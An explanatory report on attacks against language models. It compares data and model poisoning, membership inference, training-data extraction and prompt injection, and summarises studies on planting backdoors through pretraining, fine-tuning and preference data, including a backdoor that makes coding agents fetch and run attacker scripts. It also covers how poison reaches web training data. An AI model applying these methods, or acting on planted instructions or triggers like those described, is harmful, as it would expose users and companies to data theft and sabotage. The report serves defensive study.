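# Data poisoning compared with privacy attacks and prompt injection, and why company use of AI widens the attack surface

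## What are these attacks, and what does each require of the attacker?

Data poisoning, privacy attacks and prompt injection all attack an artificial intelligence (AI) model through the data that goes into it and the answers that come out. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training data to make the trained model behave as they want. A privacy attack extracts restricted information from the model or the systems around it. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads, and the model follows them instead of, or as well as, its intended instructions. Attackers can do all of this without breaking into a computer, by using channels that are open by design, such as a web page that a developer will collect for training, a chat box or an inbox. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can feed something into it or get something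 out of it.

These attacks are part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine-learning systems. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, as report AI 100-2e2025. The report classifies the known attacks and gives them a common set of names.

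### How a language model reaches its users

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). In the first stage of training, called pretraining, its developer runs enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, through the model and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the predictions are good. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of text, far more than anyone could check by hand.

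Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Some examples are sample answers for the model to imitate. Others are comparisons in which people mark the best of several answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. A company that gets a model from someone else can often fine-tune it again on its own records.

After training, a model's parameters usually stay fixed, and everything else reaches the model as text. The developer of an application writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, which might tell the model to act as a concise financial assistant. The context is all the text the model has when it answers, which includes the system prompt, the user's request, and any documents or tool results the application has fetched. Prompt injection exploits the fact that commands and data arrive in the same stream of text.

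Three additions make a model more useful to a company. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application searches a document store for each request and places the results in the context, so the model can answer from last week's price list without retraining. With memory, the application saves notes from one session and adds them to the context in later ones. An agent is a program in which a model repeatedly chooses actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and receives the results. Misleading a chatbot produces a wrong answer, but an attacker who misleads an agent may get it to run code or exfiltrate private data, which means moving the data to a place the attacker can read.

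Different organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application development. A company can therefore suffer from an attack on a step it did not handle.

### Goals and capabilities

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks along five dimensions. Of these, the attacker's goal and capability best distinguish poisoning, privacy attacks and prompt injection.

Attackers have four possible goals. An availability breakdown stops other people from using the system, for instance through a planted instruction that makes the model do a long, pointless task before every answer. An integrity violation makes the system produce what the attacker wants, such as insecure code from a coding assistant. A privacy compromise gives the attacker restricted information: training data, the model's parameters or design, or documents that the model can read. Security engineers would normally call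 much of this "confidentiality", but researchers in this field tend to call it all "privacy", so the word covers a stolen system prompt as well as an exposed medical record. The fourth goal, misuse enablement, applies only to generative AI. The attacker wants to get round restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use, and a prompt written for that purpose is a jailbreak.

The capabilities describe what the attacker can reach:

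- Training data control is the ability to insert or change some of the examples a model learns from. Anyone who publishes a page that a developer later collects has a little of it, and so does a person whose answers or ratings go into fine-tuning.
- Model control is the ability to change the parameters themselves. Openly released parameters give it to everyone who downloads them, and some vendors sell a limited form as a fine-tuning service.
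- Query access is the ability to send the model requests and see its output. It ranges from a plain chat window to an interface that also returns the probability of each token, which is more useful to an attacker.
- Resource control is the ability to change something that the model will read while it works, such as a web page, a shared document or an email.

Model control is the hardest of these to get when the model runs on someone else's servers. But an attacker does not need control of the victim's copy, and can instead alter another copy, publish it and wait for other people to build on it.

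Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its design and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and works through the same interface as ordinary users, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst possible adversary, while black-box attacks are the most practical. An attack success rate, the share of test attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, means little unless the reader knows what knowledge and access the test gave the attacker.

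Set against these two dimensions, the usual comparison of poisoning, privacy attacks and prompt injection turns out to be lopsided. Poisoning and prompt injection are methods. A privacy compromise is a goal, and either method can serve it. The index to the NIST taxonomy reflects this. For generative AI, it lists prompt injection under all four goals and indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions come from a third party, under three. Backdoor poisoning appears under integrity violations and again under privacy compromises. Membership inference, by contrast, appears only under privacy, because its name already describes what the attacker wants to find out. (Model poisoning sits apart under "supply chain attacks", a heading that names a route and not a goal, so the index itself is not perfectly tidy.)

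A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns in training, and the trigger is the input that sets it off. A backdoor could compromise privacy if its trigger made the model print the customer records in its context. In the older literature on predictive models, such as image classifiers, backdoors are the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the later input, because the attacker has to plant the behaviour and then present the trigger. With a language model, the attacker may not need to control the later input, because the trigger can be a word that ordinary users type anyway.

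A company that lists "prompt injection" and "privacy" as separate risks will therefore either count some incidents twice or find that neither team is responsible for them. It may also choose the wrong protection. For example, differential privacy, a training guarantee that limits how much any single record can change the resulting model, protects records in the training data but not a contract that the application has fetched and put in the context.

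The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that NIST's scheme covers only part of the field, as does each of two other common references, the ATLAS framework from the non-profit MITRE and the top-ten lists from the software-security group OWASP. Cisco was promoting its own framework, though two of the NIST taxonomy's six authors were also Cisco employees. The criticism is fair at least for agents, because the taxonomy's 2025 edition has only a two-paragraph section on their security. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that concentrates on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

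### Six attacks compared

An attacker can poison a model through its training data (data poisoning) or by tampering with its parameters directly (model poisoning), for example before publishing the model for others to build on.

Two privacy attacks target what a model has retained from training. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can be damaging even when the attacker already has the record. For example, if the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, knowing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Training data extraction means getting the model to reproduce text it was trained on.

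Prompt injection is direct or indirect, depending on who supplies the instructions. In the direct form, a user types instructions that override the application developer's. In the indirect form, a third party hides instructions in a document, email, web page or tool result that the model reads while handling someone else's request.

| Attack | When it happens | Access it needs | Who is harmed | How long it lasts | What repair involves |
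|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Pretraining or fine-tuning | Training data control | Users of the model and of products built on it | As long as the model stays in use, sometimes through further training | Finding the bad examples, then retraining or repairing the model |
| Model poisoning | Before the victim adopts the model | Model control | Companies that build on the model, and their users | As for data poisoning | Replacing the model, or trying to remove the backdoor |
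| Membership inference | After deployment | Query access and a candidate record | The person the record describes | The model keeps leaking until someone replaces it; the disclosure is permanent | Retraining without the record, or with differential privacy |
| Training data extraction | After deployment | Query access; knowing part of the text helps | People and firms whose text the model memorised | As for membership inference | Retraining without the text, or trying to make the model "unlearn" it |
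| Direct prompt injection | During use | Query access | Usually the application's operator, or people whose data it can reach | Usually one conversation | Ending the session, then tightening filters and permissions |
| Indirect prompt injection | During use | Resource control | Often the user | As long as the model keeps reading the planted text | Removing the text and undoing any actions the model took |

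The entries on duration and repair describe the usual case, and they follow from what each attack changes. Poisoning changes the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in pretrained models persisted after downstream users fine-tuned the models, and after additional safety training. Defenders who know that a backdoor exists can try to remove it by retraining the model or by pruning it (deleting parts of the network). Finding the backdoor is harder, because nobody can audit a file of parameters the way a programmer can often audit open-source code.

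Prompt injection does not change the model's parameters. Once the planted text is removed, the model's next answer is normal, although removing the text does not recall an email the model has already sent. The distinction between prompt injection and data poisoning is less clear when the attacker's text gets into a place that the application consults repeatedly. Knowledge base poisoning (planting documents in the store that a RAG system searches) and memory poisoning (getting an agent to save attacker-supplied content that it will trust in later sessions) both last well beyond one conversation without changing the model.

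Membership inference and training data extraction do not alter the system, so the defender needs to stop the leaks rather than repair the model. The thorough method is to retrain the model without the records in question, either from scratch or from an earlier saved version. Adjusting the existing parameters to reduce the records' influence takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees, and researchers have extracted data that a model had supposedly unlearned. Neither approach takes back what an attacker has already copied.

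The harm column helps decide who should pay for defences. In direct injection the attacker is the user, so the operator has an obvious reason to act and can ban the account. Indirect injection often makes the application harm an honest user, who may never see the instructions that caused it.

### An example: the Ostrey assistant

Ostrey, a fictional maker of garden pumps, gives its staff an AI assistant. A vendor supplied the model, and Ostrey fine-tuned it on 50,000 support tickets. Each ticket contains a customer's message and the staff reply, and many include a name, address and telephone number. The assistant searches the company's shared documents through RAG. It also reads the support inbox and can send email. Only people with a staff login can chat with it, but anyone can file a ticket or write to the inbox.

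Ostrey is exposed to all six attacks. In data poisoning, a customer repeatedly files tickets containing the same odd phrase, each about a fault for which staff always grant a refund. The next round of fine-tuning then teaches the model to promise a refund whenever the phrase appears. In model poisoning, an intruder at the vendor alters the model's parameters before Ostrey receives it, so that a code word switches off its refusals. A contractor with a staff login but no access to the tickets could attempt membership inference by using a copy of a neighbour's complaint to test whether it was among the 50,000. The same contractor could attempt training data extraction by typing the opening words of a ticket in the hope that the model will complete it, including the telephone number. In a direct prompt injection, an employee types instructions that override the developer's rule against showing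 salary files. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider sends the support inbox an email with a hidden instruction to forward the latest supplier contract to an outside address, and the assistant follows it while summarising the morning's messages for somebody in sales.

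## How much does it take to poison a model?

As few as 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor in a language model during pretraining, even when the model trains on hundreds of billions of tokens. This finding comes from experiments in which the documents were placed directly in the training data and the backdoor's behaviour was fairly harmless. An attacker who publishes text on the open web first has to get it past a developer's filters, and more damaging behaviour has so far taken much more poisoned data. Attacks on the later stages of training need fewer examples, but the attacker has to get them into data that developers usually collect privately.

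### How a backdoor forms

Suppose a few hundred documents in the pretraining data contain an odd string of characters that is always followed by gibberish. Training on each of these documents makes the model a little more likely to produce random tokens after the string. No clean document contains the string, so the clean data does little to correct the association, however much of it there is. Because the model also trains on billions of ordinary sentences, it behaves normally until the string appears. A developer who runs the usual tests will see normal scores, because the tests do not contain the string.

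Vassilev and colleagues distinguish between backdoor, availability and targeted poisoning. Availability poisoning makes a model worse at everything, so that people stop using it. In an early example, researchers trained a spam filter on spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate emails, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. In a simple version, the attacker mislabels training examples. This may require a large share of the data, and the owner can usually detect the damage because accuracy falls.

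Targeted poisoning changes the model's response to a few inputs the attacker chose in advance, such as questions about a particular company, and doesn't require a trigger in the input. Backdoor poisoning can affect any input that contains the trigger. In the first demonstration, in 2017, a small patch on a picture made an image classifier assign the picture to a category the attacker had chosen.

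With language models, the categories of poisoning attack overlap. The AI company Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who puts a trigger on certain websites so that a model produces gibberish whenever it retrieves a page from those sites. This is an availability attack carried out through a backdoor.

### The 250-document study

Early experiments on pretraining let the attacker control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption the attack looks harder as models grow, because the attacker needs more poisoned text. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens. In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough regardless of model size. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs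 Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes these experiments, which were then the largest on pretraining poisoning.

The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. Each contained some ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of clean text, and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models in all.

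To measure the attack's success, the team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores high. An increase of 50 means the text is visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work in any of them.

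The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Doubling or halving the clean text for a model of a given size made little difference either. The team found the same pattern when they taught an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, but the number of poisoned examples the model had processed predicted the attack's success.

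"Near-constant" is a fair but inexact description. In Anthropic's published charts, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the larger ones. With 500 documents, the increases are hard to tell apart across model sizes.

The team state that they did not demonstrate a successful attack from end to end. The study did not test models above 13 billion parameters, or whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the team continued to train the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Gibberish is also easy to plant. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training.

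The experiments also assumed that the poisoned documents were already in the training set. Anthropic argues that getting them there is the attacker's main difficulty, and that the number of documents matters less. Someone who could guarantee that a developer would train on a particular web page could make the page longer.

### Getting poison into the training data

An attacker who posts text on the web does not control whether a developer will train on it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of an attacker's text would reach the training data if it were posted in the comment sections of other people's websites. The estimate multiplies three probabilities: that a page accepts comments, that a comment remains after software extracts the page's text, and that the page then passes the developer's filters.

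The team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use as raw material, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid attacking real sites, they replaced the comments on saved copies with poisoned ones, averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the software used to build Dolma 3, an openly published training set. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed rule-based checks for problems such as length and repetition. The language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left. Together, the three filters let through 5.5% of the pages that remained after extraction.

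The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, but a script can skip all except the 6,500 or so that have a comment section.

The filters passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments, not much lower than the 7.2% for pages with their original comments, so they were not detecting the poison itself. Most of the losses came from filters that reject most web pages anyway.

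Several things could make the true rate lower. Many sites block automated posting in ways that a saved page does not show, so a site with a comment box may not accept a post from a script. Commercial developers may also collect and filter pages differently from the makers of Dolma 3. The dose is also much smaller, since 250 comments contain far less text than the earlier study's 250 documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens each. Gibberish may be especially likely to fail, because some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed the gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims.

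Graf and colleagues found that placing adverts fails as a way to poison training data, even though an advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of sites at once. When someone visits a page, a script in the browser fetches the advert and puts it in an empty slot. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it, before any script has run, so it records the slot without the advert. Some crawlers run the scripts, but the team concluded that the main content of the adverts still does not reach the plain text that developers use.

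A publisher may distribute a training set as a list of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker can buy domains on the list after their registrations lapse and put new content there. Attackers can also target Wikipedia, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of its tokens. An attacker needs to know which sources a developer uses for either method, so both are easiest against developers who publish their data.

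### From gibberish to a harmful command

The October 2025 study left open whether poison in pretraining could still cause real damage after all the later stages of training. A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that it could. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by typing commands on the user's computer. This training had three stages, which used sample answers, human preferences, and reinforcement learning (trial and error) on command-line tasks.

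The poisoned model had learned to respond to a trigger with a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace the script at any time, and so can use the same backdoor to steal files and later to delete them.

Hu and colleagues tested two triggers. One was a rare string that never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to plant it somewhere the agent will read it. The other was file paths containing a particular company's name, which people at that company would type in the course of their work. The table gives the success rates after all the training, for the more effective of the two kinds of poison they tried.

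| Model size | Ordinary file path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

For these figures, the team ran each test request 32 times and counted a success if the agent produced the malicious command at least once. An agent that did so on 8% of single tries would score about 93%, because the chance of 32 failures in a row is 0.92 to the power of 32, or roughly 7%. The largest model's score therefore does not mean that it obeyed the trigger nine times out of ten. The measure still suits an agent that thousands of people use every day, since the attacker needs only one success.

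The poisoned models looked normal on ordinary work. At 4 billion parameters, they averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After all the training, they picked the right program to run in 67.2% of command-line tasks, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They got the whole command right in 11.5% of tasks, compared with 11.9%. Without the trigger, they produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples, and the clean models never produced it.

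At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the training set contained 100 million poisoned tokens in roughly half a million documents, far more than 250. If the estimate for web comments applied here, an attacker would have to try to poison nearly 400 million pages to get that many documents into the training set.

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses on the 4-billion-parameter model, with the rare string as the trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of requests. That dose is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study. About the same amount of poison therefore created a reliable backdoor in a raw model, but a more harmful backdoor rarely worked after further training. The team trained only one model at each of these low doses, and a dose 20 times higher produced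 the command on slightly fewer requests, 0.8%. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, although the command never appeared in the same tasks without the trigger.

The malicious command was always the same string. It is still unknown whether poisoning can plant behaviour that adapts to the situation, such as subtle flaws tailored to each program a coding agent edits.

### Are larger models harder to poison?

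The three pretraining studies appear to disagree about how model size affects poisoning. Souly and colleagues found that size made little difference, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found that later training removed more of the poisoning's effect from larger models.

Graf and colleagues tested targeted poisoning, which has no trigger. Their poison favoured one brand over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the attacker's brand. With 0.1% poison, that rate rose by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model, which had 65 million parameters, and by 19.0 in the largest, which had 1.3 billion. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the increase shrank to 7.4 points in the smallest model, about 40% of the original effect, and to 2.6 points in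 the largest, less than 15%.

| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the poison taught | Gibberish after a trigger | A malicious command after a trigger | A preference for one brand, with no trigger |
| Model sizes (parameters) | 600 million to 13 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Dose | Same number of documents at every size | 0.1% of 100 billion tokens at every size | Fixed share of a training set that grew with the model |
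| Measure | Increase in perplexity | At least one success in 32 tries | Change in preference |
| Later training on clean data | None in the main experiment | Three stages | One stage |
| Effect of greater size | Little or none | More success | Less of the effect survived fine-tuning |

Before any later training, the results are similar. Souly and colleagues found a roughly constant effect across model sizes, and so did Graf and colleagues at their highest dose. At Graf and colleagues' lowest dose, 0.001%, the effect before fine-tuning grew with model size, from 3.0 to 11.2 points, but the larger models had also trained on more text, so the largest had seen 20 times as much poison as the smallest. The studies mainly disagree about how much of the effect survives later training, which only Hu and colleagues and Graf and colleagues measured across model sizes.

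One likely reason is the goal of the attack. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations changes how a model answers ordinary questions, such as a question about two aircraft makers. It does little to change how the model responds to a trigger that seldom or never appears in the fine-tuning data. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could explain both trends. They would pick up a rare trigger more readily, and would also respond more strongly to any clean examples relevant to the poison.

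The studies also measure success differently. Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 tries magnifies a weak effect. The brand scores after fine-tuning differ from those of clean models by only two or three points at the larger sizes, and this gap may be partly noise because the set of test questions is small. Training amounts differ too. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, or about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest, while the other two studies kept this ratio constant in their main comparisons.

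*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why the effect of a dose depends on such conditions. The theory covers general damage rather than backdoors, describing how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text when a share ε of its training data is bad.

Halder and colleagues trained language models with different values of ε, the share of the training data that is poisoned. The damage followed a power of ε that was not a whole number and that changed with the model's size and the length of training. They prove that this cannot happen if a well-trained model sits at the bottom of a smooth valley of error. In such a valley, a short step in any direction raises the error roughly in proportion to the square of the step's length. A small share of poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to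 ε, so the damage would grow with ε².

They then built a simplified model that can. Each training example carries information about only one of many features, and a few examples carry extreme values. The chance of a value above t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extremes. The learner caps extreme values at a ceiling, τ. A higher ceiling preserves more information from rare clean examples, but it also lets each poisoned example pull harder. The best ceiling balances the two errors, and the balance depends on how much clean data there is:

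- When clean data is scarce, each feature has only a handful of clean examples, and they cannot outweigh a single poisoned one. Poison reaches few features but shifts each of those by about τ, so the damage has the form Kτ^(−q) + Cετ², where K and C are constants. With the best ceiling, it grows as ε^(q/(q+2)).
- When clean data is ample, every feature has many examples of both kinds. The pull of the poison averages out to about ετ before it is squared, and the damage has the form (Aτ^(−(q−1)) + Bετ)², where A and B are constants. With the best ceiling, it grows as ε^(2−2/q).

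For q = 2, the exponents are ½ and 1. If a developer removes 99% of the poison, the damage falls 10-fold when clean data is scarce and 100-fold when it is ample.

A rare trigger resembles the scarce case, because almost no clean text shows what should follow it. Adding clean data about other things does not dilute the poison, which fits the finding that a constant number of documents is enough. A preference between two well-known brands is closer to the ample case, because the web and the fine-tuning data contain plenty of competing text. This is only an analogy, since Halder and colleagues used larger doses than the backdoor studies, measured overall quality, and present the link between their simplified model and real language models as a hypothesis.

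These findings give a company choosing a model no reason to expect a larger one to be safer from a backdoor with a rare trigger. Larger models may be more resistant to propaganda that has no trigger, but the evidence for this covers only models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

### Fine-tuning and preference data

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, and poisoning it takes correspondingly little text. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

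In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned a model by altering 90 of its 24,500 fine-tuning examples. The 90 were 2% of the 4,500 examples in which the model refuses a harmful request. The researchers added a trigger phrase to each request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. The resulting model complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the phrase and almost none of the others.

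At Ostrey, the pump maker, 90 tickets would be less than 0.2% of the 50,000 used for fine-tuning. The experiments do not show how many tickets it would take to teach the assistant to promise refunds, but they suggest that a persistent customer could file enough. They also suggest that adding more years of clean tickets would give Ostrey little protection.

After fine-tuning a model on sample answers, developers often train it further on preference data, meaning people's comparisons of answers. When Sanderson and colleagues did this with clean preferences, the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. A company that tested the model at that point would probably conclude that the backdoor was gone.

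The backdoor was dormant, however, and a little poison in the preference data brought it back. Here the attacker swaps the preferred and rejected answers whenever the trigger appears. The result depended on how the developer used the preferences:

- In direct preference optimisation, the model trains on the comparisons themselves. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning 2% of the comparisons was enough on its own for a success rate of 100%, while smaller doses fell short. When the attacker had also altered 0.5% of the refusals in the earlier stage, about 22 examples, a dose of 1% or less brought the success rate close to 100%.
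- In the older method, a separate reward model learns from the comparisons to score answers, and the main model then trains to get high scores. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons achieved little by itself, and so did altering 2% of the refusals. Together they made the backdoor work.

Checking each dataset separately can therefore miss an attack. If the same attacker can tamper with both stages of training, two amounts of poisoned data that each look harmless on their own can combine into a working attack.

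Other findings on preference data vary widely. *SAFER* (2025) cites one experiment that planted a backdoor by poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, and another that manipulated a model by flipping 0.3% of the labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker who adds new comparisons may need many of them. These results may not conflict, since attaching one behaviour to a trigger is a smaller change than misleading the training as a whole.

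The attacker's main problem at these stages is getting access to the training data. Anyone can post a comment on a website, but fine-tuning and preference data usually come from contractors, staff or customers. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get hired as a contractor, but note that there is much less research on how practical this is than on poisoning web text. A company that fine-tunes on customer messages removes this problem for the attacker, because its customers write part of the data.

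### Doctored models

An attacker who can change a model's parameters does not need to tamper with the victim's training data. Much of the research on model poisoning concerns federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and send the changes to a central server. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker usually has to control a large share of the participants to ruin the shared model. A backdoor is easier to plant, but most backdoors fade if the compromised participants stop taking part regularly. A company that downloads a finished model is more exposed, because a single supplier has controlled all the parameters.

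If such a company then fine-tunes the model, the backdoor may weaken. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor in three open coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When a model read code containing a certain comment, it issued a command to send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. To imitate an unsuspecting customer, the team then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean examples of software work, followed by reinforcement learning.

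Before the customer's training, the backdoor worked every time. Clean fine-tuning cut the success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% for the three models, in order of size. Reinforcement learning then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each test here was a single try, so a 20% success rate is much more serious than it would be in the experiments that allowed 32 tries. None of the models issued the command in 100 tests without the trigger.

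An attacker can also make a backdoor more likely to survive the customer's training. Zhan and colleagues did this by giving the doctored models extra training before release, without using any of the customer's data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's success rate was still 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. In the 30-billion-parameter model, it was 37% and then 36%.

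Benchmark tests could reveal some poisoned models. The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a standard set of software problems, while the version with the basic backdoor solved only 6.7%. A customer who tested both would have had good reason to investigate. The smaller models showed no such drop, because the originals solved none of the problems and the poisoned versions solved a few.

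## What can an attacker learn about a model's training data?

An attacker can often tell whether a company fine-tuned a model on a particular record, especially if the company trained the model on the same data several times. The same attacks do little better than guessing on pretraining data. Most training text is hard to extract from a model, although researchers have recovered almost all of some famous novels from commercial models.

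### Membership inference as a guessing game

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger trains a model on a random set of records from a larger population, then tosses a coin to decide whether to show the attacker a record from the training set (a member) or a new one from the same population (a non-member). The attacker queries the model and guesses whether the record is a member. Blind guessing is right half the time, so an attacker who consistently does better must be getting information from the model.

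The simplest attack uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the record. For a language model, the loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log p over the tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave each token based on the tokens before it. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so the attacker sets a threshold and guesses "member" whenever the loss is below it.

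Using loss alone to infer what a model trained on confuses training text with text that is easy to predict. A ticket that says "Thank you for your quick reply" has a low loss in any competent model, while a rambling complaint about a pump and a family of newts has a high loss even in a model that trained on it.

Shadow models correct for this. The attacker trains their own models to imitate the target, using similar data, and so knows exactly which records went into each. In the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, some of the shadow models train on the record in question and the others do not. The attacker measures the record's loss in every shadow model and fits a bell curve to each group. The score is the ratio

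Λ = p(ℓ | trained on the record) / p(ℓ | not trained on the record)

where ℓ is the target model's loss on the record, and each p is the height of that group's curve at ℓ. The attacker guesses "member" if Λ is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the newt complaint has an average loss of 2.0 in shadow models that trained on it and 2.6 in those that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If its loss in the target model is 2.1, Λ is about 20, which is good evidence of membership. Suppose the thank-you note averages 0.50 in shadow models that trained on it and 0.52 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If its loss in the target model is 0.50, Λ is 1.02, which is almost no evidence. The loss attack would rank the thank-you note as more likely to be a member than the complaint, because its loss in the target model is lower.

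### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues tried the loss attack on an image classifier, using equal numbers of members and non-members. It was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it was most confident of membership. Its successes came from recognising non-members, which does no harm.

They also compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right about any given person 50.05% of the time. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker.

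Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate (the share of members the attacker correctly flags) at a very low false positive rate (the share of non-members the attacker wrongly flags). At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the loss attack correctly flagged none of the members.

The false positive rate has to be low because members are usually rare. Imagine an attacker with 100,000 candidate records, of which 1,000 are members. With a true positive rate of 10%, the attacker flags 100 members. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, they also flag 99 of the 99,000 non-members. About half of the 199 flagged records are therefore real members, and the attacker has missed the other 900. In general, the share of flagged records that are members, called the precision, is

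precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where π is the share of candidates that are members, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. If half the candidates were members, the same attack would have a precision of 99%. If the false positive rate rose to 1%, the attacker would flag 990 non-members and the precision would fall to 9%.

The rates in this example are close to what LiRA achieves against a badly overfitted model, one that fits its training examples much better than new ones. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel et al., 2026) reports that LiRA, using 256 shadow models, identified 10.3% of an image classifier's training examples at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Standard measures against overfitting cut this to 2.7%. When the classifier was also built from a pretrained model, the rate fell to 0.5% and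 accuracy on new images improved.

Even these figures overstate what an attacker could achieve, because they come from thresholds set with the target's own training data. A real attacker has to set the threshold using shadow models, and it may not work as well on the target. When Jebreel and colleagues set thresholds this way for the less overfitted classifier, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001% and assuming that 1% of candidates were members, precision averaged 67% and varied greatly between target models.

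### Test sets that give away the answer

Much of the early evidence that membership inference works on language models came from faulty tests. To test an attack, researchers need text that a model trained on and comparable text that it did not train on. A widely used test set, WikiMIA, took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. The two groups also differ in subject and style. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which a simple classifier that only counted words, and never queried the language model, identified 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%. This was far better than the best published attack on the same test set.

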